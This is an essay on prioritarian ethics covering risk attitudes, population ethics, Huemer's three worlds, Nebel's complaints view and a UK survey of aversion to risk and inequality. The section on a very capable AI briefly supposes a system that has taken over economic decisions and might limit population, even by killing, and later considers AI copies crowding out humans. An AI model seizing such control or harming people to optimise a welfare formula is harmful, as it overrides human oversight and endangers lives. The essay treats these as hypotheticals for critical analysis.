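The prioritarian version of the theorem assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is untrue. Pietro Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance are enough to require adding up the quantities whose average each person maximises. If some people are more cautious than others, those quantities are different functions of well-being for different people.

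Risk-prioritarianism, one reading of the theorem, accepts this. On this view, well-being has its own scale, on which people can be compared, and the moral value of a gain depends on both the person's level of well-being and her attitude to risk. The view must therefore put different people's curves on a common scale. One proposal uses two reference levels, a moderately bad life and a moderately good one. It scales a cautious person's curve to match the slope of a risk-neutral person's at the lower level, and a risk-seeking person's curve to match that slope at the upper level.

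Suppose the two levels are 25 and 65. Bruno is cautious, with the curve 10√w, and Alda is risk-seeking, with the curve w²/130. A risk-neutral person's curve would have a slope of 1 throughout.

| Gain | Moral value if Bruno gets it | Moral value if Alda gets it |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 25 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| From 65 to 75 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

If both are badly off, the ten units should go to Bruno, and if both are well off, they should go to Alda. So it matters who is at which level, contrary to an assumption shared by utilitarians, prioritarians and most of their rivals. The view keeps a weaker form of impartiality, because if Alda and Bruno swapped both their prospects and their attitudes to risk, the ranking would swap too.

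The main argument for treating them differently is that both would agree to it in advance. Suppose they know that they will either both be at 15 or both be at 65, with even odds, and that one of them will then get ten more units. If a coin decides who gets the units, each has an equal chance of ending at 15, 25, 65 or 75. If Bruno gets them when both are at 15 and Alda gets them when both are at 65, he ends at 25 or 65 and she ends at 15 or 75. All these prospects average 45, but the second policy gives him less risk than the coin does and gives her more, so both prefer it.

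The agreement is less persuasive once both are actually at 15. Alda gets nothing, and she no longer has the chance of 75 that was supposed to compensate her. If the good circumstances were never possible, she never had that chance. Risk-prioritarians reply that we justify general principles to people, not single decisions. Another argument is that people are responsible for their attitudes to risk, just as someone who goes surfing in a thunderstorm is more responsible for being struck by lightning than someone who stays at home. But attitudes to risk seem to depend at least partly on temperament, and it is hard to believe that a relief agency should consider two starving people's attitudes to risk when deciding which of them to feed.

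### Three ways to apply a concave curve to a gamble

Suppose now that Bernoulli is true, so that a gamble averaging 50 is as good for a person as a certain 50. A prioritarian who faces uncertainty must decide whether to apply g before or after averaging over the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three rules:

- **Ex post prioritarianism** calculates the prioritarian sum for each possible outcome and then takes the probability-weighted average of these sums.
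- **Ex ante prioritarianism** calculates each person's average well-being over the possibilities, applies g to each average and adds up the results.
- **Expected equally distributed equivalent prioritarianism** finds, for each possible outcome, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels.

Carlie and Dave can each have a life at 46 for certain, or they can take one of two gambles. In the split toss, a coin decides which of them has a life at 80 and which a life at 20. In the shared toss, both end up at 80 or both at 20. With the square root as g, each rule treats these options as equivalent to the following certain levels for both people:

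| Rule | Split toss | Shared toss | Certain 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| Ex ante | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 45 | 50 | 46 |
| Utilitarian | 50 | 50 | 46 |

The ex post rule ranks the certain 46 above the split toss, which violates ex ante Pareto because Carlie and Dave would each expect 50 from the toss. The rule also ranks the certain 46 above the shared toss. The two people are always equal in the shared toss, so inequality between them cannot explain this ranking.

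The ex ante rule satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates state dominance, the principle that an option is better if it leads to a better outcome however the uncertainty resolves. However the coin lands in the split toss, one person will be at 80 and the other at 20, and a square-root prioritarian thinks that outcome is worse than 46 each. If she follows the ex ante rule, she chooses the toss even though she knows it will turn out worse by her own standards.

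No other way of extending the concave sum to gambles avoids this conflict. Any rule that satisfies Pigou-Dalton ranks two people at 50 above one at 80 and one at 20. State dominance then implies that a certain 50 each is better than the split toss, which leaves one person at 80 and the other at 20 however it lands. Ex ante Pareto implies that the two are equally good, because each person's average is 50 either way. Leximin and the generalised Gini rules face the same conflict. Utilitarians do not, because they are indifferent between (80, 20) and (50, 50).

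| Rule | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Lets the chooser ignore people who are sure to be unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | yes | no | yes |
| Ex ante | no | yes | yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | yes | only when everyone shares the same fate | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | yes |

The equally distributed equivalent looks like a good compromise in the case of the shared toss, but it makes unaffected people relevant again. If we consider only Carlie, a toss between 80 and 20 is worth 50 and beats a certain 49. If we add Dave, who will be at 20 whatever she does, the toss is worth 32.5 and the certain option is worth 32.9, so the ranking reverses. The more unaffected people we include, the closer this rule comes to the ex post rule in Carlie's case.

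Ex ante prioritarians can appeal to fairness. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin for a benefit can be better than giving it to one person outright. The ex ante rule ranks the split toss higher because it gives both people an average of 50, while giving Carlie the life at 80 leaves Dave with 20 and no chance of more. The ex post rule ranks the two equally. Harsanyi doubted that randomising makes an allocation fairer, and argued that the lottery of birth had in any case already given everyone an equal chance of every position.

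The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve disagree and argue that we should decide as we would with full information. If we knew how the coin in the split toss would land, we would choose 46 each, whether it was heads or tails. So it is hard to see why we should choose the toss merely because we do not yet know who will lose. Their argument seems stronger than Diamond's when the gamble is an ordinary policy with winners and losers. Diamond's has more force when a good cannot be divided and somebody must go without.

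Prioritarians who follow Nils Holtug judge choices by their actual outcomes. For decisions under uncertainty, they ask which procedure best promotes good outcomes. They reject ex ante Pareto because they think what ultimately matters to a person is how her life actually goes.

The conflict disappears if Bernoulli is false and the curve describing each person's caution is g. Carlie and Dave would then each regard the split toss as no better than 45 for certain, and would choose the 46 themselves. If the two curves differ, utilitarians and ex post prioritarians both violate ex ante Pareto.

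### Priority within one life

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that the ex post rule leads to bad decisions about a single person. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their example, Anandi will soon develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must have treatment before anyone knows which.

| | Level if severe | Level if slight | Average | Ex post score (square root) |
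|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The treatment for the slight impairment has the higher average, so under Bernoulli it is better for Anandi. The ex post rule picks the other treatment, although the choice affects nobody else. This result requires only a mild curve, with γ above about 0.38 in the γ family.

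Otsuka and Voorhoeve compare Anandi with two people who face no uncertainty. Bernard will have the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala will have the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. The numbers are the same as Anandi's, so the ex post rule favours Bernard exactly when it favours treating Anandi for the severe impairment. They conclude that the rule ignores the separateness of persons, because Bernard can complain if somebody better off is helped instead of him, while Anandi is not competing with anyone for treatment.

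Some prioritarians reply that their principle only resolves conflicts between people, so it does not apply to Anandi. But then a trivial effect on someone else can change the recommendation. If the treatment for the slight impairment would also make a neighbour lose a minute's sleep, there is a conflict and the curve applies again. Parfit proposed combining the ex post and ex ante rules, which softens the result but requires another judgement about how much weight to give each.

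Holtug thinks the curve does apply in one-person cases. If a child called Friedrich might have a bad life or a good one, and would receive the same five-unit benefit in either, the benefit seems morally more urgent in the bad life. It may be more urgent there, but that does not explain why someone acting only for Friedrich should give him a prospect that is worse for him.

The ex ante rule avoids the objection, and so does the equally distributed equivalent if the calculation includes only Anandi. A prioritarian can adopt Adler's account of claims and say that Bernard has a stronger claim than Chimwala because Bernard is worse off. That answers the charge of ignoring competing claims, but Anandi's case still counts against the ex post rule for anyone who accepts Bernoulli.

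### Caution as extra weight on bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the veil of ignorance but changes the theory of rational choice used behind it. In her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse possibilities because they are worse than the others, and doesn't discount large amounts of well-being. Behind the veil, each possibility is a person's life, so the worst-off person gets the most weight and the result is a generalised Gini rule.

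Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, illustrates the calculation with Bob at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300. In her example, a benefit that everyone has counts in full, one that only the best-off two-thirds have counts for 4/9 of its size, and one that only the best-off third have counts for 1/9. (The weight is the square of the group's share.) So:

100 + (4/9 × 100) + (1/9 × 100) ≈ 156

If all three were at 200, the value would be 200. The plain average is 200 in both cases.

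Philosophers usually read a rule of this form as egalitarian because it penalises inequality. Buchak denies that inequality is bad in itself. She compares judging how well a society is doing to judging the strength of a chain. One engineer may use the average strength of the links and another the strength of the weakest link. They measure each link in the same way and disagree only about how far each determines the strength of the chain. Similarly, she thinks that only individual lives have value in a society, but that the lives of the relatively worse off do more to determine how well the society is doing.

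This is a coherent way to avoid Parfit's levelling-down objection without his absolute scale, but it has a drawback in both halves of her theory. Expected utility theory includes an axiom called independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of some third prospect to both does not change which is better. The Gini rule's ranking of Able and Baker depended on how well off the remote Rick was. Behind the veil, Rick's life is the third prospect, because the chooser has the same one-in-three chance of living it whichever option she takes. Letting it change her choice violates independence, just as letting it change the moral ranking violates separability. Anyone who finds the violation of separability odd therefore has some reason to distrust the violation of independence.

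The correspondence goes well beyond Buchak's theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) show in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* that many alternatives to expected utility theory lead to social rankings that philosophers regard as egalitarian, including those based on rank. Arguments of Harsanyi's kind thus tend to turn a theory of caution for one person into a theory of distribution, and they give people who do not already accept that theory of caution little reason to favour priority for the worse off.

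### Letting a self-interested chooser decide

Aggregative principles, a further family of proposals, take this idea literally. In place of a social welfare function, the planner follows the choice that a self-interested person would make if she had to face everybody's life in some combined form. That person might live every life in turn, enter Harsanyi's lottery with an equal chance of each life, or face the same set of lives with no probabilities attached.

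Living every life in turn gives the same ranking as total utilitarianism if the person maximises a utility function and the utility of living several lives in turn is the sum of their separate utilities. Under similar conditions, the lottery gives average utilitarianism. Real people do not fit these conditions. Someone who prefers her best years to come last would care about the order of the lives, and someone impatient would care less about later lives. A person who has already read *Moby Dick* may prefer to read *Oliver Twist* next, so she would value variety between lives in a way that none of the people living them would.

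This approach still requires a choice of γ, although its supporters see an advantage in not having to specify a social welfare function. If Nagel's parent imagines living both children's lives, she still has to decide whether 20 and then 10 is better than 25 and then 9. If she imagines entering the lottery instead, her answer depends on how cautious she is. A planner who uses a model of actual human choices will copy the attitudes behind those choices, including ones unrelated to what people owe one another.

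### Acting for other people under uncertainty

An agent, human or artificial, that acts for others must decide whether to apply the priority weighting before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. If it scores each outcome by summing the square roots of people's well-being and maximises the expected score, it follows the ex post rule and will choose a certain 46 over the split toss. It must average each person's prospects before taking the square root to reach the ex ante verdict. A designer or a charity can easily make this choice in a line of code or a spreadsheet formula without noticing. A donor who avoids programmes that might achieve nothing is cautious about the total good she does, which is a separate matter.

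The order matters most when the risks are large. Suppose Carlie's and Dave's futures depended on 100 independent coin tosses, each adding or subtracting 0.3 units, instead of one toss adding or subtracting 30. Both would very probably end up within a few units of 50, and the ex post rule would value the prospect at about 49.96 units for each of them. An agent can therefore mostly ignore the dispute when it makes many small, unrelated decisions for the same people, but not when it advises on surgery or somebody's livelihood.

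Such an agent should also be careful about unanimity. Carlie may favour a gamble because she is sure the coin will land heads, and Dave may favour it because he is sure it will land tails. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whose argument Greaves reports, hold that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. On that view, the agent should respect Carlie's and Dave's attitudes to risk but use the best available probabilities.

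*Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) develops a method that takes account of individuals' attitudes to risk and also guarantees fairness in the final outcome, and applies it to unemployment benefits and climate catastrophes. If such a method is averse to inequality in well-being and respects state dominance, it must sometimes reject a gamble that everyone involved would accept, even when they all agree on the odds. The agent can at least explain to Carlie and Dave that it refused the split toss because one of them was certain to end up at 20.

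## Populations of different size

A climate policy, a health programme or a powerful AI system can change how many people ever live, as well as how well they live. To rank such outcomes, a prioritarian also has to decide at what level of well-being g equals zero. This choice doesn't affect the ranking when the number of people stays the same, because adding a constant to g raises every outcome's score by the same amount. When the numbers differ, the constant counts once per person, so a positive constant raises the score of a larger population more. Adding someone at level w now adds g(w) to the world's score, so the addition improves the world if w is above the zero level and makes it worse if w is below.

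The usual formulas put that crossing point in odd places. At γ = 2, g(w) = −1/w is negative at every level, so adding a happy person at level 100 would lower the total by 0.01, and the best world would be an empty one. Adding a constant raises the curve but cannot make it cross at zero, because the curve falls without limit as w approaches zero. The logarithm crosses at level 1, and which lives are at level 1 depends on the unit of measurement. Only the curves with γ below 1 cross at zero.

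Population ethicists usually set the zero of the well-being scale at a neutral life. *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* (Asheim and Zuber 2014) follows this convention, under which a life above zero is worth living for the person who lives it and a life below zero is not.

### Why concavity makes the repugnant conclusion worse

Parfit noticed that if we judge populations by total well-being, any large population of people with excellent lives is worse than some larger population of people whose lives are all barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. The table gives the smallest population at level 1 that outranks 100 people at level 100.

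| γ | People needed at level 1 | Their total well-being, against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 0.75 | 317 | 317 |
| 0.9 | 159 | 159 |

The utilitarian gives up the excellent lives only for a greater total of well-being, while the square-root prioritarian would accept about a tenth as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this implication of prioritarianism the Super-repugnant Conclusion.

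This follows because the curve gives the most weight to the first units of well-being in a life, and every added person brings a new set of first units. In a fixed population, that weight directs help to people who would otherwise be badly off. But the 1,001 people at level 1 would not exist in the other outcome, so they would not be badly off in it, and the usual reason for the weight does not apply.

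### Lives below zero

The power and logarithmic curves fail for lives with so much suffering that they fall below neutral. Negative four has no real square root, and the logarithm is undefined at zero and below. Mirroring the square root, so that a life at −100 counts as −10, would reverse the priority among the people who are worst off, because the mirrored curve is steepest near zero. Raising someone from −100 to −99 would count for about a twentieth as much as raising someone from −1 to 0.

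The Kolm-Pollak form works at every level. In its basic version, −exp(−kw), it is negative everywhere, so it needs a constant of 1 to make a neutral life count for nothing. With k = 0.01, the formula becomes g(w) = 1 − exp(−w/100), and it gives these results:

| | Utilitarian sum | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| People at 1 needed to outrank 100 people at 100 | 10,001 | 6,353 |
| People at −1 needed to be worse than 100 people at −100 | 10,001 | 17,098 |

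The second row concerns the negative repugnant conclusion, which says that enough lives slightly below neutral are worse than a smaller number of lives in torment. Concavity increases the number of slightly bad lives needed, because it gives the most weight to units of well-being far below zero.

The same feature gives prioritarians a moderate version of a common view about having children. Many people think that creating a miserable person is bad but that creating a happy one is not good. Taken strictly, that view implies it would be better if everyone stopped having children, since a few children will have miserable lives and nothing can compensate for them. On the exponential curve, a life at −100 outweighs two lives at 100 but not three. I think this is one of the better consequences of extending a concave sum to new people, although it does not address the lives at level 1.

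### What the repairs cost

Parfit at one point suggested not applying the priority view to comparisons between populations of different sizes. This is safe, but it gives no guidance to someone choosing between climate policies that would lead to populations of different sizes. Another proposal counts only the people who exist in every outcome under comparison, so it gives no weight to the suffering of anyone who would exist under some options but not others.

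**Averaging** divides the concave sum by the number of people. With the square root, 100 people at 100 score 10 and any number of people at 1 score 1, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But an added life can count the wrong way. If everybody is at −100, creating a person at −50 raises the average, even though that person's life is not worth living. If everybody is at 100, creating a person at 90 lowers the average, even though that person has a very good life and harms nobody. Parfit's objection also applies, since whether it is good to have a child would depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

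**Critical levels** are associated with the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson. An added life improves the world only if its well-being is above some level c, and a person at level w contributes g(w) − g(c). Suppose c is 25 and g is the exponential curve. Lives at level 1 then make an outcome worse, so no number of them can outrank 100 people at level 100. However, 5,303 people at level 26 can, so the repugnant conclusion returns for lives just above c.

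Asheim and Zuber report a harsher result, which they credit to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and call the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Each life between zero and c counts as a loss, so a large enough number of these lives ranks below any given population in torment. With the same curve and c = 25, 919 people at level 1 rank below 100 people at −100. Under a plain sum with the same critical level, 521 people at level 1 would be enough, so concavity softens this result without removing it. The sum implies the Repugnant Conclusion if c is zero and the Very Sadistic Conclusion if c is any higher.

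Leximin with a critical level is no better. In Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's version, a population of 101 people barely above the critical level outranks a population of 100 people with excellent lives. In Arrhenius's suggested version, a population of one person at 50 outranks a population of ten billion people at 100 and one person at 49.

**Rank-discounted sums** are Asheim and Zuber's own proposal. They order people from worst off to best off and multiply each contribution by a weight that shrinks at every step:

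β × [u(lowest) − u(c)] + β² × [u(second lowest) − u(c)] + …, with β between 0 and 1.

Here u is an increasing function that plays the same role as g. The weights β, β², β³ and so on have a finite sum however many people there are, which limits how much any number of people at one level can contribute. For example, if u is the square root, β = 0.99 and c = 0, a hundred people at level 100 score about 628, while a population at level 1 scores less than 99 whatever its size. The rule avoids the repugnant conclusion without a positive critical level, and it never counts the creation of a life below neutral as an improvement.

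It gives up most of separability to do this. Asheim and Zuber's axioms let us ignore an unaffected person only if that person is worse off, or better off, than everybody who is affected. The level that a new person must reach also depends on who else exists. With these same numbers, someone who joins 100 people at level 100 improves the world only if she is above about 40. If she joins 1,000 people at level 100, she must be above 99.99, so adding a person at 99 makes that world worse, even though her life would be wonderful and would harm nobody else.

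The weights also concentrate on the worst off as a population grows. At β = 0.99 the thousandth person from the bottom has about 1/23,000 of the weight of the worst-off person, so in a country of millions the rule is close to leximin. Asheim and Zuber prove that if we replicate two populations enough times, the rule ranks them as leximin does, whatever β is. A β nearer to 1 means that more replication is needed, but it also makes the rule behave more like a critical-level sum in populations of ordinary size.

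Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, describe the alternatives as two tyrannies, one in which a single worst-off person decides everything and one in which enough better-off people do. Rank-discounting avoids both, but how close it comes to either depends on how many people there are.

### Huemer's three worlds

The problems so far might seem to concern only how prioritarians should treat extra people. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, uses extra people to argue that priority is mistaken even when the population is fixed. He compares three worlds:

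| World | People | Total well-being | Sum of square roots | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 101 | 101 million | 10.05 million | 10.05 |
| A+ | the same million at 102, another million at 1 | 103 million | 11.10 million | 5.55 |
| B | both millions at 50 | 100 million | 14.14 million | 7.07 |

His argument has three steps:

1. A+ is better than A. The first million gain a unit each, and the second million get lives worth living.
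2. A is better than B. It has a higher total and a higher average, and neither world contains any inequality.
3. So A+ must be better than B, since whatever beats A also beats anything worse than A.

But A+ and B contain the same people, and B replaces a huge gap with perfect equality while lowering total well-being by 3%. Anyone who cares about equality or priority in the usual way will prefer B. Huemer concludes that they are wrong. *Egalitarianism Is False*, an online essay by a utilitarian, restates the argument and says that it also refutes prioritarianism.

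Someone who values equality seems most likely to reject step 1, because A is perfectly equal and A+ is not. Huemer replies that A+ is better for the people at the top and no worse for the people at the bottom, so preferring A would mean preferring a world that is better for nobody. He also anticipates that egalitarians will limit their view to fixed populations, but this does not help them, because his final comparison is between A+ and B, which have the same members.

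A prioritarian who adds up square roots accepts steps 1 and 3 but rejects step 2, because her sum ranks B first, A+ second and A last. Her view is therefore consistent, and whether the essay refutes it depends on how bad it is to rank B above A. Huemer anticipates this reply and says that it begs the question, since its only support is the view under attack. He adds that every major theory of population he surveys, apart from the priority view, ranks A above B.

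I think Huemer is right that ranking B first is a drawback, but wrong about what this establishes. B has more people than A but less well-being, both in total and for each person, so ranking it first is the Super-repugnant Conclusion with less dismal lives. That is a good reason not to add up g across populations of different sizes. It is a weaker reason to give up ranking B above A+, because a prioritarian can keep that judgement and accept step 2 if she rejects step 1. Averaging the square roots does this, and ranks A first, B second and A+ last. She cannot consistently accept steps 1 and 2 and also rank B above A+.

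A critical level is another possible escape, since lives at level 1 would then count against A+. The essay replies that we can place the people at the bottom slightly above the critical level and run the argument again. This works when the level is close to zero. But if the level is 25 and we move the bottom group to 26, the total in A+ rises to 128 million, against 100 million in B. A square-root prioritarian then already prefers A+, so the conclusion no longer troubles her. If we instead raise everybody in all three worlds by 25, B has a higher total than A, and step 2 no longer covers the comparison. Only a prioritarian with a steep curve, such as γ = 2, still prefers B when the bottom group is at 26, and she still has to choose between the steps.

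### Priority for people who might exist

Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, argues that we owe priority to people who can be better or worse off because of what we do, so priority may not be a claim about sums. His main case involves one future person whose identity is uncertain. The safe option gives that person a life at well-being level 49, whoever it is. Under the risky option, the person is equally likely to be Ann, with a life at 0, or Bob, with a life at 100.

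The average square root is 7 for the safe option and 5 for the risky one, so an ordinary prioritarian chooses the safe option, and would do so even if both futures were Ann's. Nebel thinks the two cases differ. If both futures were Ann's, we could justify the gamble to her by pointing out that it raises her expected well-being from 49 to 50, but if the other future is Bob's, we would be risking her life for someone else's benefit.

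Nebel therefore replaces the sum with complaints. A person has a complaint if another option would have left her better off and our choice did not give her the best expected well-being in the cases where she exists. Her complaint is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is. On this view, we should choose the option with the weakest complaints, weighted by their probability. If nobody has a complaint, we should choose whichever option is better from an impartial standpoint.

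Nebel counts it as a virtue of his view that it does not imply the repugnant conclusion, but the view does not rule the conclusion out either. Suppose that we can create either 100 people at well-being level 100 or a larger number of different people at level 1. People who never exist cannot complain, so the impartial standard decides. Nebel assumes that an outcome with a higher total and a higher average is better, which favours the 100 people over 1,001 others. A population of 10,001 would have a higher total but a lower average, and he leaves such cases to whatever theory of population his reader prefers. His proposal therefore removes only what concavity adds to the problem that utilitarians already face.

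Huemer's worlds are harder for Nebel's rule. Between A and A+, only the first million can complain, and they complain about A. Between A and B, they complain about B, and the second million have no complaint about A because they would not exist in it. Between A+ and B, the people at level 1 in A+ have the stronger complaint. So the rule picks A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. Nebel presents it as a rule about what to do and says that it does not rank outcomes, so this cycle is not a contradiction. But a planner who compared the options two at a time could keep switching between them indefinitely.

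### A welfare function for a very capable AI

An AI system that could redistribute resources and influence birth rates would face these questions directly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider what such a system might maximise if it had taken over the main decisions of the economy and its goals were compatible with human flourishing. At each moment, before discounting the future and allowing for the risk of extinction, welfare is

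N^ν × u( [c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ) ),

where N is the number of people and the c's are their consumption. The parameter μ, which is at most 1, sets the aversion to inequality and corresponds to 1 − γ. The parameter ν runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much numbers count.

Growiec and Prettner describe three special cases. With μ = 1 and ν = 1, the system follows Bentham and aims for the largest possible population, with lives barely worth living. With μ = 1 and ν = 0, it maximises the average, and they warn that it might limit the population by means ranging from birth control to killing. As μ approaches minus infinity, with ν = 0, it gives weight only to the person who consumes least.

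The warning about killing depends on averaging well-being at each moment, as the formula does, because someone who dies then drops out of every later average. If the system averaged well-being over whole lives, a person it killed would still count, with a shorter and presumably worse life.

A second difficulty is that μ and ν are less independent than they look, because the bracket adds up consumption without dividing by N. If a fixed total is shared equally, doubling the number of people doubles the bracket at μ = 0.5, so the system has a reason to increase the population even at ν = 0. At μ = −1, doubling the number cuts the bracket to a quarter. Someone who increased the aversion to inequality would therefore also change the policy on births, perhaps without noticing. Because the formula starts from consumption, μ also combines the diminishing value of money with priority to the worse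 off.

Dividing by N inside the bracket would solve the first of these problems, since the bracket would then be the equally distributed equivalent. If we also replace consumption with well-being and drop u, the rule multiplies that equivalent by N^ν. In a fixed population, it agrees with the ordinary concave sum. The number of people at level 1 needed to outrank 100 people at level 100 now depends only on ν. It is 10,001 at ν = 1 and just over a million at ν = 0.5, while at ν = 0 no number is enough. So a prioritarian can avoid the Super-repugnant Conclusion just by changing how she combines the equivalent with the number of people. But the rule has the familiar drawback of rejecting Huemer's first step. With the square root and ν = 1, A+ scores about 62 million and A scores 101 million.

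The choice matters more for a system that controls how many people there are than for one that only compares two populations. Suppose the system has 10,000 units of well-being to divide. A utilitarian sum is the same however many people share them. A sum of square roots always rises when more people share them, so the system would keep dividing. With the square root and a critical level of 25, it would stop at 100 people with 100 units each, because the best level is then always four times the critical level. Someone who set the critical level at 25 as the minimum for a worthwhile addition might not realise that this also sets the standard of living at 100.

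### Copies and utility monsters

Growiec and Prettner expect decision-making power to concentrate in one AI system, partly because digital code can be copied perfectly and at no cost. If some programs have well-being, and each copy counts as a separate individual, copying also becomes the easiest way to raise total well-being. A concave sum makes this worse. Hardware that could give one digital mind a life at level 100 might instead run 100 copies at level 1, and the square-root score would rise from 10 to 100. A critical level above 1 would count those copies as losses, and rank-discounting would limit their combined contribution.

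The other worry about digital minds is that one of them might gain far more well-being from resources than any human does. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. Suppose a human gets one unit of well-being from each unit of resources, a digital mind gets 100, and they have 100 units to share.

| γ | Human's share | Digital mind's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian sum) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 1.0 | 99.0 |
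| 1 (logarithm) | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 9.1 |
| without limit (leximin) | 99.0 | 1.0 |

A mildly concave function barely helps the human. Under the logarithm, the digital mind's greater efficiency doesn't affect how resources are split, and under steeper curves the digital mind gets the smaller share because it needs fewer resources. Some proposals for AI objectives use another safeguard, an upper bound on what any one individual can contribute to the total.

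Neither curve protects the human when there are many such minds. If she shares the resources with 99 of them instead of one, her portion falls from 50 units to 1 under the logarithm, and from about 91 to about 9 at γ = 2. A system that followed either curve would give nearly everything to a million copies of an extraordinary mind, even though it would not give everything to a single one.

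## A survey that measured utility curves for life satisfaction

The arguments so far leave the steepness of a concave rule to judgement, mostly that of philosophers, but researchers can also ask the public. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) offered 300 people in the UK hypothetical gambles with life satisfaction, some for themselves and some for a whole society. They used the answers to estimate how much each respondent valued each level of satisfaction. Because everybody faced both kinds of gamble, the survey also tests the idea behind the veil of ignorance, that people's caution about their own lives matches their aversion to inequality.

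### Five lives and twelve gambles

The team recruited respondents in April 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, with quotas for age, sex and voting intention. The respondents were not a random sample of the public. The team described the sample as nationally representative in the preprint, but as "quasi-representative" in the abstract of the journal version (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2026).

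Respondents read about five imaginary people, A to E, and guessed how satisfied each would be with life on a scale from 0 to 10. Person A loves a well-paid job, sees a lot of family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Person E cannot work, visit anyone or exercise, is always lonely and often struggles to pay the bills. The median ratings for A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Half the respondents gave their ratings before the gambles and half afterwards, and the order made no systematic difference to the results.

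The gambles followed a method from health economics called the standard gamble. A person chooses between a certain outcome and a risky option that could turn out better or worse, and the odds are changed until the person switches. In the personal version, someone with a chronic health condition and a life satisfaction of 8 could choose between a treatment that would keep her at 8 and one that would raise her to 10 if it worked but lower her to 6 if it failed. In the societal version, the respondent took the role of a policymaker choosing between a policy that left everybody at their present level and one that improved most people's lives but made some people's worse. Respondents were told that the policy would affect the policymaker too, but not which group she would be in.

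Each respondent faced four personal gambles and four societal ones. Each of these covered three neighbouring levels, with death as the level below E. Four more personal gambles, some with wider gaps between levels, served as a check on the first four. Every gamble began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. If the respondent refused, the chance fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and then by factors of ten to 1 in a million.

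### From odds to an aversion ratio

Write U(worse), U(now) and U(better) for the value a respondent places on the three levels, and p for the chance of the worse one at which she is exactly torn. Expected utility theory then says:

U(now) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

Rearranging gives p × [U(now) − U(worse)] = (1 − p) × [U(better) − U(now)]. The aversion ratio, λ (lambda), is the value lost in a one-step fall divided by the value gained in a one-step rise, so:

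λ = (1 − p) / p

Someone who is torn when a step up and a step down are equally likely has a λ of 1, which is neutral. Someone who is torn when the chance of a step down is 1 in 5 has a λ of 4, so a step down matters four times as much to her as a step up.

The survey never observed p directly. It observed the last odds a person refused and the first she accepted, and Cooper and colleagues took the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale. Only a few values of λ are therefore possible:

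| Last odds refused | First odds accepted | Midpoint used for p | λ recorded | Where the true λ could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 2 | 0.71 | 0.4 | below 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.32 | 2.2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 6.1 | 4 to 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.032 | 30.6 | 9 to 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0032 | 315 | 99 to 999 |

The median λ was 2.2 in all four personal gambles. In the societal gambles, it was 6.1 when nobody could die and 30.6 when some people would die. A median λ of 6.1 means the median respondent refused the policy when it would harm one person in five and accepted it when it would harm one in ten.

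No row records a neutral answer. Respondents who said they couldn't choose were shown the next odds down. Under the midpoint rule, someone who couldn't choose at 1 in 2 and then accepted 1 in 5 gets a λ of about 1.24. The same rule gives 3.5, which appears among the published quartiles, for someone who couldn't choose at 1 in 5 and then accepted 1 in 10. So a perfectly neutral person, who has no reason to prefer either option at even odds, scores 0.4 if she accepts, but is counted as averse if she can't choose (1.24) or refuses (2.2).

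### Most people were averse, and more so for others

Excluding the gambles with death, 79% of respondents were averse to personal risk and 87% to societal inequality. Cooper and colleagues classified each person by converting each λ to (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), which equals 1 − 2p, and averaging the results. A person therefore counts as averse if their average break-even chance is below one half. Some of the 79% and 87% may be nearly neutral people who were counted as averse only because the grid was coarse. The societal medians are harder to explain that way, because at least half of the respondents would not harm one person in five to benefit the other four by the same amount.

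According to the report, 73% were also more averse to societal inequality than to personal risk, although under the veil of ignorance the two should match. But the heading of that column in the results table has a "greater than or equal" sign. If the heading is right, the 73% includes people whose two scores were identical, as expected under the veil. The shares for single gambles, which range from 79% to 86%, fit this reading, because two single answers on such a coarse scale will match more often than two averages. The medians still suggest a real difference, at 2.2 against 4.0 when each person's answers are averaged.

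The two scores correlated at 0.62, so people who were cautious for themselves also tended to be cautious for others. Part of this correlation may come from the format, since anyone who habitually refused a first offer would score high on both.

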